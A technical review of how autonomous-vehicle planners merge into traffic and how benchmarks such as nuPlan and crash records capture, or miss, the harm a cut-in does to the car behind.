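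In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in reinforcement learning. When they gave their planner predictions of what nearby human drivers would do next and treated those predictions as certain, the cars drove faster, but fewer finished without a collision and the ride became rougher. To address this, they value each action under the least favourable forecast within a margin that grows with the uncertainty. If the forecast gives an 80% chance that a driver will yield and the margin is 10 percentage points, the planner uses 70%. This kept most of the extra speed and reduced collisions.

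On a simulated two-lane road, Cheng and colleagues' full method completed every run, while two methods that treat predictions as certain completed 94% and 91%. A simple rule-based car-following method also completed every run, but with rougher acceleration. The study simulated general multi-lane traffic and did not measure the follower's response separately, so the results support caution about uncertain predictions but do not show how much of the harm affects the car behind.

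### Planning for what the car will find out

Both errors come from treating the follower's behaviour as known. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a framework for planning when an important part of the situation is hidden. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the observations each state produces, and a reward for each outcome. The planner cannot see the state directly, so it acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states that it updates by Bayes' rule. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every possible belief.

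An example shows the advantage over a fixed plan. Suppose the merging car estimates a 70% chance that the follower will yield. It assigns a penalty of 100 to forcing a follower who won't yield to brake violently, 5 to letting the follower pass, and 1 to waiting a second beside the gap to see what happens.

| Plan | Cost if the follower yields | Cost if it does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
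| Enter at once | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Let the follower pass | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Watch for a second, then decide | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |

The last plan has the lowest expected cost, but only a planner whose plans can branch will find it. Its advantage also depends on how much the car learns by watching for a second. If one in ten drivers who won't yield looks like one who will, the expected cost of watching rises to 5.35, and letting the follower pass becomes the best choice.

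*A Belief State Planner for Interactive Merge Maneuvers in Congested Traffic* (Hubmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2018) applied this framework to merging. Hubmann's doctoral thesis, *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving*, written with BMW, describes the planner in more detail. The hidden variable is each driver's friendliness, meaning whether they will cooperate with a merge. A model trained on data predicts when drivers yield. A single policy covers choosing a gap, approaching it and merging. The car can approach a gap to learn whether the driver behind it will make room, then merge if the driver yields or follow another branch of the policy if not.

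The planner can't solve this problem exactly in the time available, so it uses a sampling method called Monte Carlo tree search. It draws a possible friendliness for each driver from its current belief, simulates a series of actions and responses, and records the total reward. It repeats this many times, concentrating on the promising branches, to estimate which first action does best. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini et al., 2023) also uses this method for merging, with a learned model of other drivers and an allowance for sensor errors.

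Hubmann shows the benefit of branching in a simulated left turn at a T-junction. One vehicle approached from the right, and another approached from the left that might continue straight on into the automated car's path or turn off. A planner with a single fixed plan had to allow for both possibilities, so it slowed down and could not enter ahead of the vehicle from the right. The POMDP planner slowed only slightly after nine seconds, which kept both options open. By twelve seconds the vehicle from the left was clearly turning off, and the automated car entered ahead of the other one. The POMDP planner did almost as well as a planner given that vehicle's route from the start. The hidden variable in this test was a driver's route, which becomes obvious once the vehicle starts to turn, whereas a driver's willingness to yield may stay ambiguous for longer.

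### Exploiting the wish to avoid a crash

Naumann and colleagues object that such a planner could exploit other drivers' wish to avoid a crash. Real drivers brake when a car cuts in, so an accurate driver model will include that braking. Cutting in sharply is then nearly risk-free in the model, and a planner that looks for the fastest safe merge will choose it. A more accurate model doesn't remove the problem, since it lets the planner calculate more precisely how sharply it can cut in without causing a crash.

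One response is to penalize the planner for the inconvenience it causes, as Sun and colleagues do with their "courteous" car. Someone then has to choose the size of the penalty, and near the end of a ramp the car's own need to merge can outweigh it, as happens with the politeness factor in MOBIL. A fixed limit is more dependable because it applies however much the merging car would gain. For example, the planner can discard every branch in which the follower has to brake harder than 3 m/s², the limit in Regulation 157.

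The planner can also assign some probability to the follower not reacting, however cooperative the follower has seemed. And it can wait to see a reaction before relying on it. The lane-change procedure of Naumann and colleagues does this by comparing the follower's actual motion with that of a cooperating driver.

The objection doesn't rule out influencing other drivers, which is unavoidable in dense traffic and which human drivers do constantly. But it suggests a useful test of whether the follower can still refuse to yield without a crash. In the running example, a merging car that enters at once fails this test if it stays at 22 m/s, but narrowly passes if it accelerates at 2 m/s².

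### A game with two roles

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, put an explicit limit on the probability of a collision. Their controller, developed at the University of Michigan and Ford, treats each encounter as a game between the merging car and one driver in the target lane. That driver has one of two roles: a driver who *proceeds* means to go first, and a driver who *yields* means to let the merging car go first. (Liu and colleagues call the roles "leader" and "follower", but these are not positions on the road.)

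The roles differ in what the driver assumes about the merging car. A driver who yields assumes that it might do anything, and picks the path whose worst outcome is least bad. A driver who proceeds assumes that the merging car will yield, and picks the best path on that assumption. Suppose the driver in the target lane scores the outcomes like this:

| | Merging car enters | Merging car stays on the ramp |
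|---|---|---|
| Driver holds speed | −100 | 10 |
| Driver brakes | 5 | 4 |

A driver who yields compares the worst outcome of each action, which is −100 for holding speed and 4 for braking, and so brakes. A driver who proceeds expects the merging car to stay on the ramp, where holding speed is worth 10 and braking is worth 4, and so holds speed.

The controller chooses among 162 candidate paths for the merging car. A lane change takes three seconds, and the paths differ in whether and when the car starts one and whether and when it abandons it and returns. Each driver in the target lane has 81 candidate paths, which differ only in speed because the model assumes these drivers stay in their lane. Solving the game repeatedly would take too long, so Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce its solutions.

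At each step, the controller then does the following:

1. It updates its belief about each driver's role from that driver's latest movement. It starts at 50% for each role and assumes that a driver's role does not change during the merge.
2. For each candidate path, it predicts how every driver would respond in each role.
3. It rejects any path whose probability of an unsafe outcome is above 10%.
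4. From the remaining paths, it picks the one with the highest expected reward for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It carries out the first step of that path and starts again.

Suppose a path is safe if the follower yields but ends in a collision if it proceeds. The collision risk is then the car's estimate of the probability that the follower proceeds, so the car may take this path only once it is at least 90% sure that the follower will yield. In the earlier worked example, the follower slowed slightly once, which raised the car's belief that it would yield from 50% to 75%. A second slight slowing would raise that belief to exactly 90%, just enough to allow the path. With several drivers, the controller adds up the risks, so a path with a 6% risk from each of two drivers fails because the 12% total exceeds the 10% limit.

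The risk of the whole merge should be lower than the 10% limit, because the car replans at every step and can still abandon the lane change. A more serious weakness is that the calculation covers only uncertainty about the follower's role. Once the model assigns a driver to "yields", it predicts a single path and counts it as either safe or unsafe. This leaves out a driver who is willing to yield but looks away for two seconds. Even if the controller did allow for one follower in twenty failing to react, it would still accept the path, because 5% is under the 10% limit.

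The objection of Naumann and colleagues applies especially strongly here. In the model, a merging car near the end of the ramp becomes steadily more likely to enter, because leaving the road carries a large penalty. Drivers who meant to proceed foresee this and slow down for their own safety. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it lets the car force its way into traffic where nobody wants to yield. Attentive drivers may realistically react this way, but the controller relies most on them slowing down when it has the fewest alternatives.

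### The 198 recorded merges

Liu and colleagues first tested the controller against simulated drivers who played the same game. When all three nearby drivers proceeded, the merging car slowed down and merged behind them. When all three yielded, it sped up and merged ahead of them. In a harder test, the other cars used the IDM and followed either the merging car or the vehicle ahead in their own lane. In one run, they all followed the vehicle ahead in their own lane, but with a relaxed 1.5 s gap. The controller inferred that the second driver was probably yielding and merged in front of that driver. The inference was wrong, but the merge succeeded because the gap was large enough.

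Liu and colleagues then tested the controller on NGSIM recordings of half an hour of morning traffic on US Highway 101. The controller replaced the human driver in each of 198 merges, while every other vehicle repeated its recorded path. The car merged successfully in 193 cases (97.5%), reached the end of its lane before merging in 4, and collided in 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to uncertainty about the other drivers' intentions and to traffic with no safe gap. In one successful merge, the car sped up to pass a truck, then merged behind it when the truck did not give way, as the original human driver had done.

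One collision in 198 merges would be far too many on a real road, since a commuter who merged twice each working day would crash about every 99 working days. But as in the test by Dong and colleagues, the replay may have caused the collision. It may also have made some of the 193 successful merges easier, because if a driver made room for the original car, that room appears in the replay whatever the controller does. The test therefore shows that the controller can find and use space in real traffic, but not that it can get a driver to make space.

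*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, a later paper from the same university, presents a controller that describes other drivers by their social attitude and personal goals. An egoistic driver counts only their own reward, an altruistic driver only other people's, a prosocial driver both equally, and a competitive driver gains from others' losses. But when the controller compares plans, it does not predict how the drivers would react to each one, because that would take too much computing. It still completed all 75 merges in highD, a set of German motorway recordings, again with replayed traffic. A planner that does not predict reactions can therefore complete every merge in this kind of test.

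The paper also compares the two controllers in one simulated scene, where a driver in the target lane moves over and leaves a gap. The game-theoretic controller's model doesn't include lane changes by other drivers, so it kept assigning a 50% probability to this driver yielding and 50% to proceeding. It slowed down and merged later, while the newer controller accelerated into the gap. The other cars in this scene followed the newer controller's driver model, which gave it an advantage.

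### Making a small move to learn more

Besides watching the follower, the merging car can probe by making a small move to see how the follower responds. Human drivers do this when they edge towards the line before committing.

Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, explain when this helps. In their simulated ramp merge, a driver on the main road cruises at a chosen speed until the merging car is close. A cautious driver then aims to go slower than the merging car, and an aggressive driver aims to go faster. The two types behave identically from a distance, so the merging car can distinguish them only by coming close enough to provoke a response.

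One study compared five versions of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each version had 300 runs against cautious drivers and 300 against aggressive ones, and there were no collisions in any of them.

| Controller | Prediction of the other driver | Merged ahead | Time taken | Closest distance | Computing time |
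|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | worst case | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 4.1 m | 0.05 s |
| Non-reactive branch | several futures, no reactions | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 2.0 m | 0.32 s |
| Reactive branch | several futures with reactions | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 2.7 m | 0.43 s |
| Explicit dual | as above, plus a reward for information | 47.3% | 4.62 s | 3.1 m | 0.43 s |
| Implicit dual | as above, but simulates how its belief will change | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 3.0 m | 1.15 s |

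Half the drivers were cautious, so a car that merged ahead of all of them and nobody else would score 50%. Predicting reactions raises the score from 4.6% to 24.6%, and probing raises it further, to 43% or more. The explicit "dual" controller earns a reward for coming close while it is uncertain, so it sometimes probes when knowing the driver's type would make no difference. The implicit "dual" controller has no such reward and probes only when it calculates that knowing the type would lead to a better merge. Its accelerations are also gentler.

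In one run, the implicit controller accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds. The other driver gave way, the car's estimate of the driver shifted quickly towards "cautious", and the car merged ahead. The other controllers merged behind in the same situation.

The implicit controller is also the slowest to compute, so Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among three of the controllers at each moment. This switching controller used the implicit dual controller in only 1.4% of steps, the reactive one in 42.3% and the robust one in 56.3%. It still merged ahead in 44.8% of runs, and its average computing time fell to 0.31 s. This is still about six times the controller's 0.05 s time step, so it would need faster hardware or software to run in a car.

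The results are probably close to the best probing can achieve, because the simulated driver follows exactly the model the planner assumes. Real drivers come in more than two types, and some would treat a sudden acceleration beside them as a challenge. The study also uses merging ahead as a measure of efficiency and directly rewards it when training the switching network. It reports how hard the merging car accelerated or braked, but not how hard the other driver did. A driver who brakes because a car suddenly moves toward them counts as "cautious", so a probe can cause the yielding it was meant to detect.

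At motorway speeds, probing also uses up space. Suppose the merging car in the running example accelerates at 2 m/s² on the ramp for two seconds, and a follower who decides to yield reacts after one second and brakes at 2 m/s². The merging car is then doing 26 m/s and the follower has slowed to 31 m/s, a drop large enough to measure. But the lag gap has shrunk from 40 m to 23 m, and Regulation 157 would require about 32 m even with its shorter delay. The merging car now has good evidence that the follower is yielding, but it should still wait for the gap to grow. It can wait or let the follower pass because it has stayed in its own lane, though either option uses more of the ramp.

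### Predictions that depend on the car's own plan

The controllers above use simple driver models with one or two hidden traits. The planner in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (August 2026) replaces them with a neural network trained on real traffic. The network predicts every vehicle's movement one step at a time. At each step, its inputs include where the merging car would be under the plan being considered, so the forecast changes with the plan.

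The planner generates many random variations of its current plan and groups similar ones together. For one representative of each group, the network predicts several possible futures and the probability of each. The planner scores every variation for progress and collision risk, with a large extra penalty if the risk passes a threshold, and then averages the variations, giving the best ones the most weight. The planner tends to prefer plans that make the other driver's intention clear, even though it has no separate instruction to probe, because they leave less uncertainty about where that driver will be and so lower the calculated risk.

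The study compared this planner with four alternatives that use the same network and planning method, which makes the effect of each design choice easier to see. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. They followed a version of the IDM instead of the network's predictions, so the test was harder than one in which drivers behave exactly as the planner assumes.

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Completed merges, adjacent lane | Collisions, on-ramp | Average time, on-ramp |
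|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 75% | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Fixed prediction | 37.5% | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Depends only on the car's previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Depends on each plan, but one path per driver | 62.5% | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Depends on each plan, but path probabilities stay fixed | 56.25% | 15% | 9.1 s |

The paper reports 20 runs for each test. The collision rates fit this, corresponding to 0, 2, 5, 4 and 3 collisions, but the merge rates do not, because 37.5% of 20 is 7.5 merges. All five merge rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 runs, with 12 merges for the proposed method and 6, 9, 10 and 9 for the others. A lead of two merges over the best alternative could easily be due to chance. Even a difference at least as large as that between 12 and 6 would occur about 7% of the time if the two planners were equally good.

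The on-ramp collisions are better evidence. The three alternatives that took the car's own plan into account collided in 12 of 60 runs, and the proposed method in none of 20. If all four methods had the same true collision rate, the chance that none of the 12 collisions would involve the proposed method is only about 2%. According to the paper, the alternatives overestimated how likely other drivers were to give way. In one example with an uncooperative driver, two of them assigned a high probability to the approaching vehicle yielding and collided with it. Making predictions depend on the plan therefore led to more completed merges in one test, but to more collisions in the other unless the planner also tracked several possible responses and how their probabilities would change.

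A planner can put the car in the wrong place by hesitating as well as by rushing. Fixed prediction took over three seconds longer than the proposed method on the ramp and still had two collisions.

The proposed method's merges were also the tightest. After merging into the adjacent lane, its car was 5.9 m from the other vehicle on average, compared with 9.2 m for the planner with fixed predictions. On the ramp, the distances were 7.0 m and 14.8 m. The cars averaged 2 to 4 m/s in these tests, so 7 m was a gap of about two seconds or more. The study does not report how hard the other drivers had to brake, so some of the method's success may have come from making them brake hard.

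## Do simulators and benchmarks detect harm to the car behind?

Most of the planners described so far were tested in simulation, where a run usually counts as a success if the car merges without a collision. This is a fair measure of the effect on the car behind only if the simulated follower drives like a real one and the score includes what happens to it. The large public benchmark nuPlan does not reliably meet either condition.

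### How simulated traffic treats a merging car

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). In an open-loop test, the car follows its recorded path whatever the planner proposes, and the score measures how closely the proposal matches what the human did. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives. Ten times a second it receives the positions of nearby road users and returns a path, a simulated controller steers the car along it, and the planner continues from wherever the car ends up. Only a closed-loop test can show what happens after a cut-in, and the outcome depends on how the other vehicles move.

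In log replay, every other vehicle repeats its recorded path. In the running example, a replayed follower would hit a merging car that stayed at 22 m/s, even though an attentive driver would have braked. Replay can also make a merge too easy, as it may have done in the NGSIM test by Liu and colleagues.

nuPlan's other option is reactive traffic, in which the IDM controls the other vehicles. They keep to the centre of their lanes and change only their speed. Each one treats as its leader the nearest object overlapping the strip of road that its own body will cover. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide, a merging car has to be 0.85 m over the line before the follower reacts. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, that is almost a second after it touches the line. The follower ignores the indicator and never opens a gap in advance. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that merging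 is tricky for the IDM, and suggest lengthening each vehicle's footprint in proportion to its speed so that others give way sooner.

Once a simulated follower reacts, it can brake harder than any real car. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) publish the settings for the IDM traffic in *AETHER*, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets: a time gap of 1.2 s, a minimum gap of 2.5 m, maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and comfortable braking of 3 m/s². Their published equations set no limit on the IDM's braking. If a car doing 22 m/s enters 15 m ahead of a follower doing 33 m/s, the equations give braking of 120 m/s². The follower slows to 3 m/s within one simulation step of a quarter of a second and avoids a collision. A real driver with a one-second reaction time could not have avoided it. These speeds are higher than those in the study's city scenes, but at any speed the equations would let a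 planner merge too close in front of a faster car without causing a simulated crash.

A test with recorded human driving also suggests that IDM traffic is unlike real traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, replayed the human driver's own path through 1,118 nuPlan scenarios (Val14). The path scored 94 out of 100 when the other vehicles also repeated their recorded paths, but 80 when the IDM controlled them. Only the traffic changed between the two tests, so it accounts for the 14-point drop.

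### How nuPlan would score a bad cut-in

According to the official documentation of nuPlan (2023), a collision counts against the planner in three cases: the car hits something stationary, its front bumper hits a moving road user, or it collides side to side with a moving road user while it is not fully inside one lane. If a moving vehicle hits it from behind, the planner is not at fault. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the score for the whole scenario to zero. So does leaving the road, driving too far against oncoming traffic, or covering less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. If none of these happens, the score is a weighted average:

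score = (5 × TTC + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) ÷ 16

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The time-to-collision (TTC) part is 1 if TTC stays above 0.95 s. But the calculation includes only vehicles ahead, cross traffic and, during a lane change or at an intersection, vehicles alongside.

Suppose the merging car in the running example stays at 22 m/s and starts moving sideways at 1 m/s while the follower is 40 m behind. The merging car touches the line after 0.85 seconds and is fully in the target lane after 2.65 seconds. A replayed follower hits its rear bumper a second after that.

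| Part of the score | What it covers | Result for this cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | front and stationary collisions, and side collisions during a lane change | no penalty, because the follower hit the rear |
| TTC | vehicles ahead, crossing or alongside | full marks, because the follower was behind |
| Progress | distance covered, compared with the human driver | full marks if the human drove no farther |
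| Speed limit | the merging car's own speed | full marks |
| Comfort | the merging car's own acceleration and turning | full marks |

The planner can therefore cause this collision and still get a perfect score. According to the documentation, the follower is also removed from the evaluation after the collision, so nothing that happens to it later can reduce the score.

If the IDM controls the follower, the follower brakes and avoids the collision that occurs in replay. The planner can still get the same score, because the rules excuse the replay collision and the score leaves out the follower's braking. With the settings and reaction rule from AETHER, the follower would react when the gap had shrunk to about 26 m and brake at roughly 41 m/s², five times what a car can achieve.

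In nuPlan, a lane change ends when the car's whole footprint is inside a single lane or a single lane connector, which is a mapped path through a junction. The documentation gives no grace period after that. nuPlan also checks this only for side collisions, so it doesn't count a rear collision against the car even while the car is still straddling the line. By contrast, Regulation 157's limit on the merging car's braking can continue after the lane change ends.

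The rules score a scenario zero if the merging car moves into a vehicle beside it, but they miss collisions in which the follower is far enough back to hit the merging car's rear bumper instead of its door.

### The case for excusing rear-end collisions

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that nuPlan penalizes only at-fault collisions because most other road users do not react. If a planner drives slightly slower than the human did, a replayed vehicle will eventually hit it, however sensibly it drives. Even in realistic traffic, a benchmark that counted every rear-end collision would penalize planners for being hit by tailgaters, and might encourage them to speed up whenever somebody drove too close.

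In AETHER, Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end planners on 55 recorded scenes, with up to three slightly different starts per scene. Each run lasted up to 12 seconds. They treated a collision as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. In all, 656 runs took place under both log replay and reactive traffic.

| Planner | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive |
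|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 50 | 1 | 28 | 32 |
| UniAD | 52 | 0 | 26 | 29 |
| GaussianFusion | 58 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| VAD | 35 | 0 | 35 | 46 |
| All four | 195 | 9 | 113 | 139 |

Under replay, 30% of runs had a not-at-fault collision, and reactive traffic removed nearly all of these collisions. Li and colleagues also conclude that replay under-counts the collisions that planners cause, but the evidence for that is weaker. The share of runs with an at-fault collision rose by about 4 percentage points with reactive traffic (95% confidence interval −2 to 10), so the rise could be due to chance.

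Of the 200 not-at-fault collisions examined with replayed vehicles, 98% were rear-end collisions. The tested car was stationary in 10% of the 200. It had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before the collision in only 6%, and harder than 3 m/s² in only 8%. Abrupt braking was therefore not the main cause. In a typical case, the tested car drove more slowly than the human had, and the replayed vehicle behind kept its recorded speed.

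This finding does not rule out bad merges by the planners. A car that enters a lane 11 m/s too slowly can cause a rear-end collision without braking, and the study does not separate collisions after a lane change from collisions in ordinary following. Most may well have happened in ordinary following, since these were city scenes lasting a few seconds. The researchers already looked back two seconds for hard braking, and could look for a recent lane change in the same way.

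These collisions nearly disappear in reactive traffic, but that result is also ambiguous. A follower that reacts instantly could avoid them, but some may have required braking that a real driver could not manage. Li and colleagues say they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. The vehicles in this traffic also never change lanes to avoid a slower car.

### PDM-Closed and learned traffic

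PDM-Closed, a planner that Dauner and colleagues built by extending the IDM car-following model, did very well under these rules. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one with the highest score. A version with a learned component for longer-range planning won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. On Val14, PDM-Closed scored 93 under log replay and 92 in IDM traffic, while a plain IDM planner scored 76 and 77.

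PDM-Closed predicts the motion of the vehicles around it, including those behind, by assuming that they keep their speed. But it scores candidate paths much as nuPlan does, and penalizes a collision only if its own car is at fault. In a merge, it could therefore predict that the car behind would hit it and still give the path a full score. Its developers did not design it to change lanes on motorways, so this is more a result of what the benchmark rewards than a flaw in their design.

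Planners can also learn to ignore harm to the car behind. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) used trial and error to train a planner that scored 91.3 under replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic. One of its design principles is that the best behaviour under the training reward should also be the best under the benchmark's metric. This is sensible if the metric is complete. But if the metric doesn't penalize a planner for being hit from behind, training to maximize it won't discourage the planner from causing such collisions.

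*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes simulated drivers more realistic by replacing the IDM with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. To save computing time, the network controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, based on their distance, relative speed and heading. The rest repeat their recorded paths. A follower that is close and approaching fast would rank high on the first two criteria. Unlike IDM vehicles, those controlled by the network can change lanes, cut in, or shift sideways to avoid a conflict.

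Peng and colleagues compared planners on a random set of scenarios and on a harder set of unusual ones:

| Driver of the tested car | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| IDM planner | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
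| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed's score drops by only one point on the random set but by about eight on the hard set, where it falls below both learned planners. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from simplified traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues had already warned that the IDM planner might have an unfair advantage when the other vehicles use a similar model. Learned traffic may likewise favour learned planners, because both imitate recorded human driving. The human recording's score rises sharply, which is better evidence that the new traffic is more realistic, though the recording also has an advantage where vehicles simply repeat what they did around the recorded driver.

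Better simulated traffic does not fix the scoring. nuPlan-R keeps nuPlan's closed-loop score and adds two measures: the share of scenarios that score above zero and the share in which every main component scores above 0.5. The cut-in in the worked example would meet both thresholds.

### Scores for lane changes

These totals combine many kinds of driving, and merging is a small part of them. nuPlan labels 73 types of scenario, and the challenge used 14, including changing lane but not joining a motorway. Dauner and colleagues give 15 m/s as the upper end of the speeds in the data, which is less than half the follower's speed in the running example.

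Karnchanachari and colleagues report separate scores for lane changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The IDM planner scored 0.61 under replay and 0.59 in reactive traffic, below its overall averages of 0.73 and 0.76. UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 0.81 and 0.74, above its averages of 0.68 and 0.67. UrbanDriver therefore did better than the IDM planner on lane changes, although it did worse overall. This fits the view that car-following is a poor basis for changing lanes, but it is not evidence of harm to followers. The IDM planner may have lost points by making less progress or by colliding with something ahead, and the published score does not separate these causes.

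The CARLA simulator tests some relevant situations more directly. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* includes a motorway exit for which the tested car has to cross a lane of moving traffic. In another scenario, a vehicle cuts in from a lane of stationary traffic, and the tested car has to brake or change lane. This second scenario tests how well the automated car responds when another vehicle cuts in, but not how well it treats the cars behind it.

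### Measuring the braking imposed on the follower

The most direct remedy is to score how hard the follower must brake to avoid contact, calculated from the lag gap and closing speed when the merging car touches the line. In the worked example, the gap at that moment is 30.7 m, and a follower with a one-second reaction time must brake at about 3.1 m/s². That is slightly above the limit in Regulation 157, even before allowing for the space the regulation requires between the cars. This measure works with either kind of traffic because it uses only the positions and speeds at the moment of entry, not the simulated follower's response.

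nuPlan already has a threshold that its developers could reuse. Its comfort rule allows the tested car to brake at up to 4.05 m/s², a value based on human driving. Applied to the follower, the same limit would catch an entry 25 m ahead, which requires 4.3 m/s², but it would let the worked example pass.

In reactive traffic, engineers could also record how hard the follower brakes. They would need to run each scenario twice, once with the merge and once with the car staying in its lane, because the follower might have braked anyway for traffic ahead. The simulated follower would also need a reaction time and a braking limit of about 8 m/s². A cut-in too close for a real driver to avoid would then cause a collision, instead of the simulated follower avoiding it by braking at 120 m/s².

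Fault rules could depend on the gap at entry. If the gap was too short, a rear-end collision in the next few seconds would count against the merging car. If it was adequate and the follower closed it later, the follower would be responsible. This would end the exemption for reckless cut-ins without penalizing planners for tailgaters. RSS assigns responsibility in a similar way. Extending the TTC calculation to vehicles behind for a few seconds after a lane change would also help. In the worked example, TTC drops below 0.95 s almost as soon as the car is fully in the lane.

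Existing software contains parts of such a test. The *Rear Collision Checker* in Autoware, an open-source driving system, checks planned turns and merges for collisions with road users approaching from behind or from the side. The *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module* in Woven Planet's toolkit for testing planners classifies each collision as front, rear or side by which edge of the automated car overlaps most with the other vehicle. An engineer could use these categories to report rear collisions separately instead of discarding them.

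Required braking, like TTC, misses a gap that is dangerously short but not closing, so the score also needs a minimum time gap. Because most driving involves no merge, averaging either measure over every scenario would hide the few merges that force the car behind to brake hard. A benchmark should therefore report both measures for lane changes alone and include the worst cases.

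## What do road tests and crash records show?

On public roads, the follower is a real driver who may brake late, speed up or fail to notice the merging car. The clearest early evidence of how automated lane changes affect such drivers comes from a 2019 road test by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation. In April that year, Tesla updated Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature for highways, so that it could change lanes without the driver confirming each change. Testers drove an updated Model 3 on highways across Connecticut. In *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), the organisation reported that the feature cut off other cars without leaving enough space, and that the Tesla's driver often had to step in.

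*Tesla's new Autopilot feature is dumber than human drivers* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) quotes the full review, which found that the system had trouble detecting vehicles approaching fast from behind and would "often cut off a vehicle that is going a much faster speed". The testers thought the car did not sense these vehicles until they were relatively close. If so, even a planner that predicted the follower's behaviour very well would have made the same mistake, because the car would still have detected the follower too late. But Jake Fisher, the organisation's senior director of auto testing, also complained that the system "can't anticipate what other drivers will do", which suggests a fault in prediction. A tester in the driving seat can't tell these faults apart, since either can make the car pull out in front of a faster one.

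Tesla replied that drivers who used the feature properly had safely completed millions of automated lane changes, according to the Associated Press article *Consumer Reports: Tesla automated lane changes are risky*. Tesla added that drivers had to opt in to the feature, which warned them to stay in control. Engadget reported that a spokesperson called safe lane changes the "driver's responsibility".

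Tesla had earlier announced more than 9 million "successfully executed" lane changes over 66 million miles. *Consumer Reports Slams Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot Update* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) pointed out that nobody knew how often a vehicle behind had to brake hard for the slower Tesla. The Los Angeles Times objected that 66 million miles is too short a distance to show that a system is safer than human drivers. It is too short to compare deaths, since fewer than one would be expected over that distance at the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. But 9 million lane changes are enough to measure hard braking, because even if only one in 10,000 forced a follower to brake hard, there would be 900 cases.

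Tesla has rebuilt much of its driving software since 2019, so the test is weak evidence about its current cars.

### Automated cars hit from behind

Evidence about newer systems comes mainly from crash reports. Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The threshold is low for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while engaged. For Level 2 systems, companies must report a crash only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The federal data may therefore omit a crash in which the vehicle behind dents a Level 2 car's bumper after an automatic lane change.

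In the NHTSA presentation *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) sorted 1,437 light-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 by type. The percentages in the table cover crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated car with its system engaged.

| | Rear-end crashes | Same-direction sideswipes |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes of this type | 446 | 303 |
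| Another vehicle hit the automated car | 435 | 285 |
| Automated car had stopped, no safety driver | 78% | 43% |
| Automated car had stopped, safety driver on board | 68% | 24% |
| Automated car was changing lanes, no safety driver | no such category | 3% |
| Automated car was changing lanes, safety driver on board | no such category | 10% |

Other vehicles hit the automated car in 97% of rear-end crashes, but Wiacek's figures don't identify which of these followed a lane change. They classify rear-end crashes only by whether the car in front was stopped, moving at a lower constant speed, or decelerating. A car that merged too slowly and kept going would have been moving when the follower hit it. Moving cars account for about a quarter of these crashes, or roughly 105, but many of them may have been in the lane for miles. A car that merged and then stopped for a queue would count as stopped.

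Some bad merges would be recorded as sideswipes instead, because a follower that swerves late may hit only the merging car's rear corner. But the automated car was changing lanes in only about ten of the sideswipes. A second NHTSA presentation on the same data, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), quotes reports of a different kind, in which a passing vehicle hit a door that a passenger had opened.

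As with nuPlan's fault rules, knowing which vehicle hit the other does not settle who caused the crash. Bloomberg reported that NHTSA began investigating Zoox, a developer of automated cars, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them.
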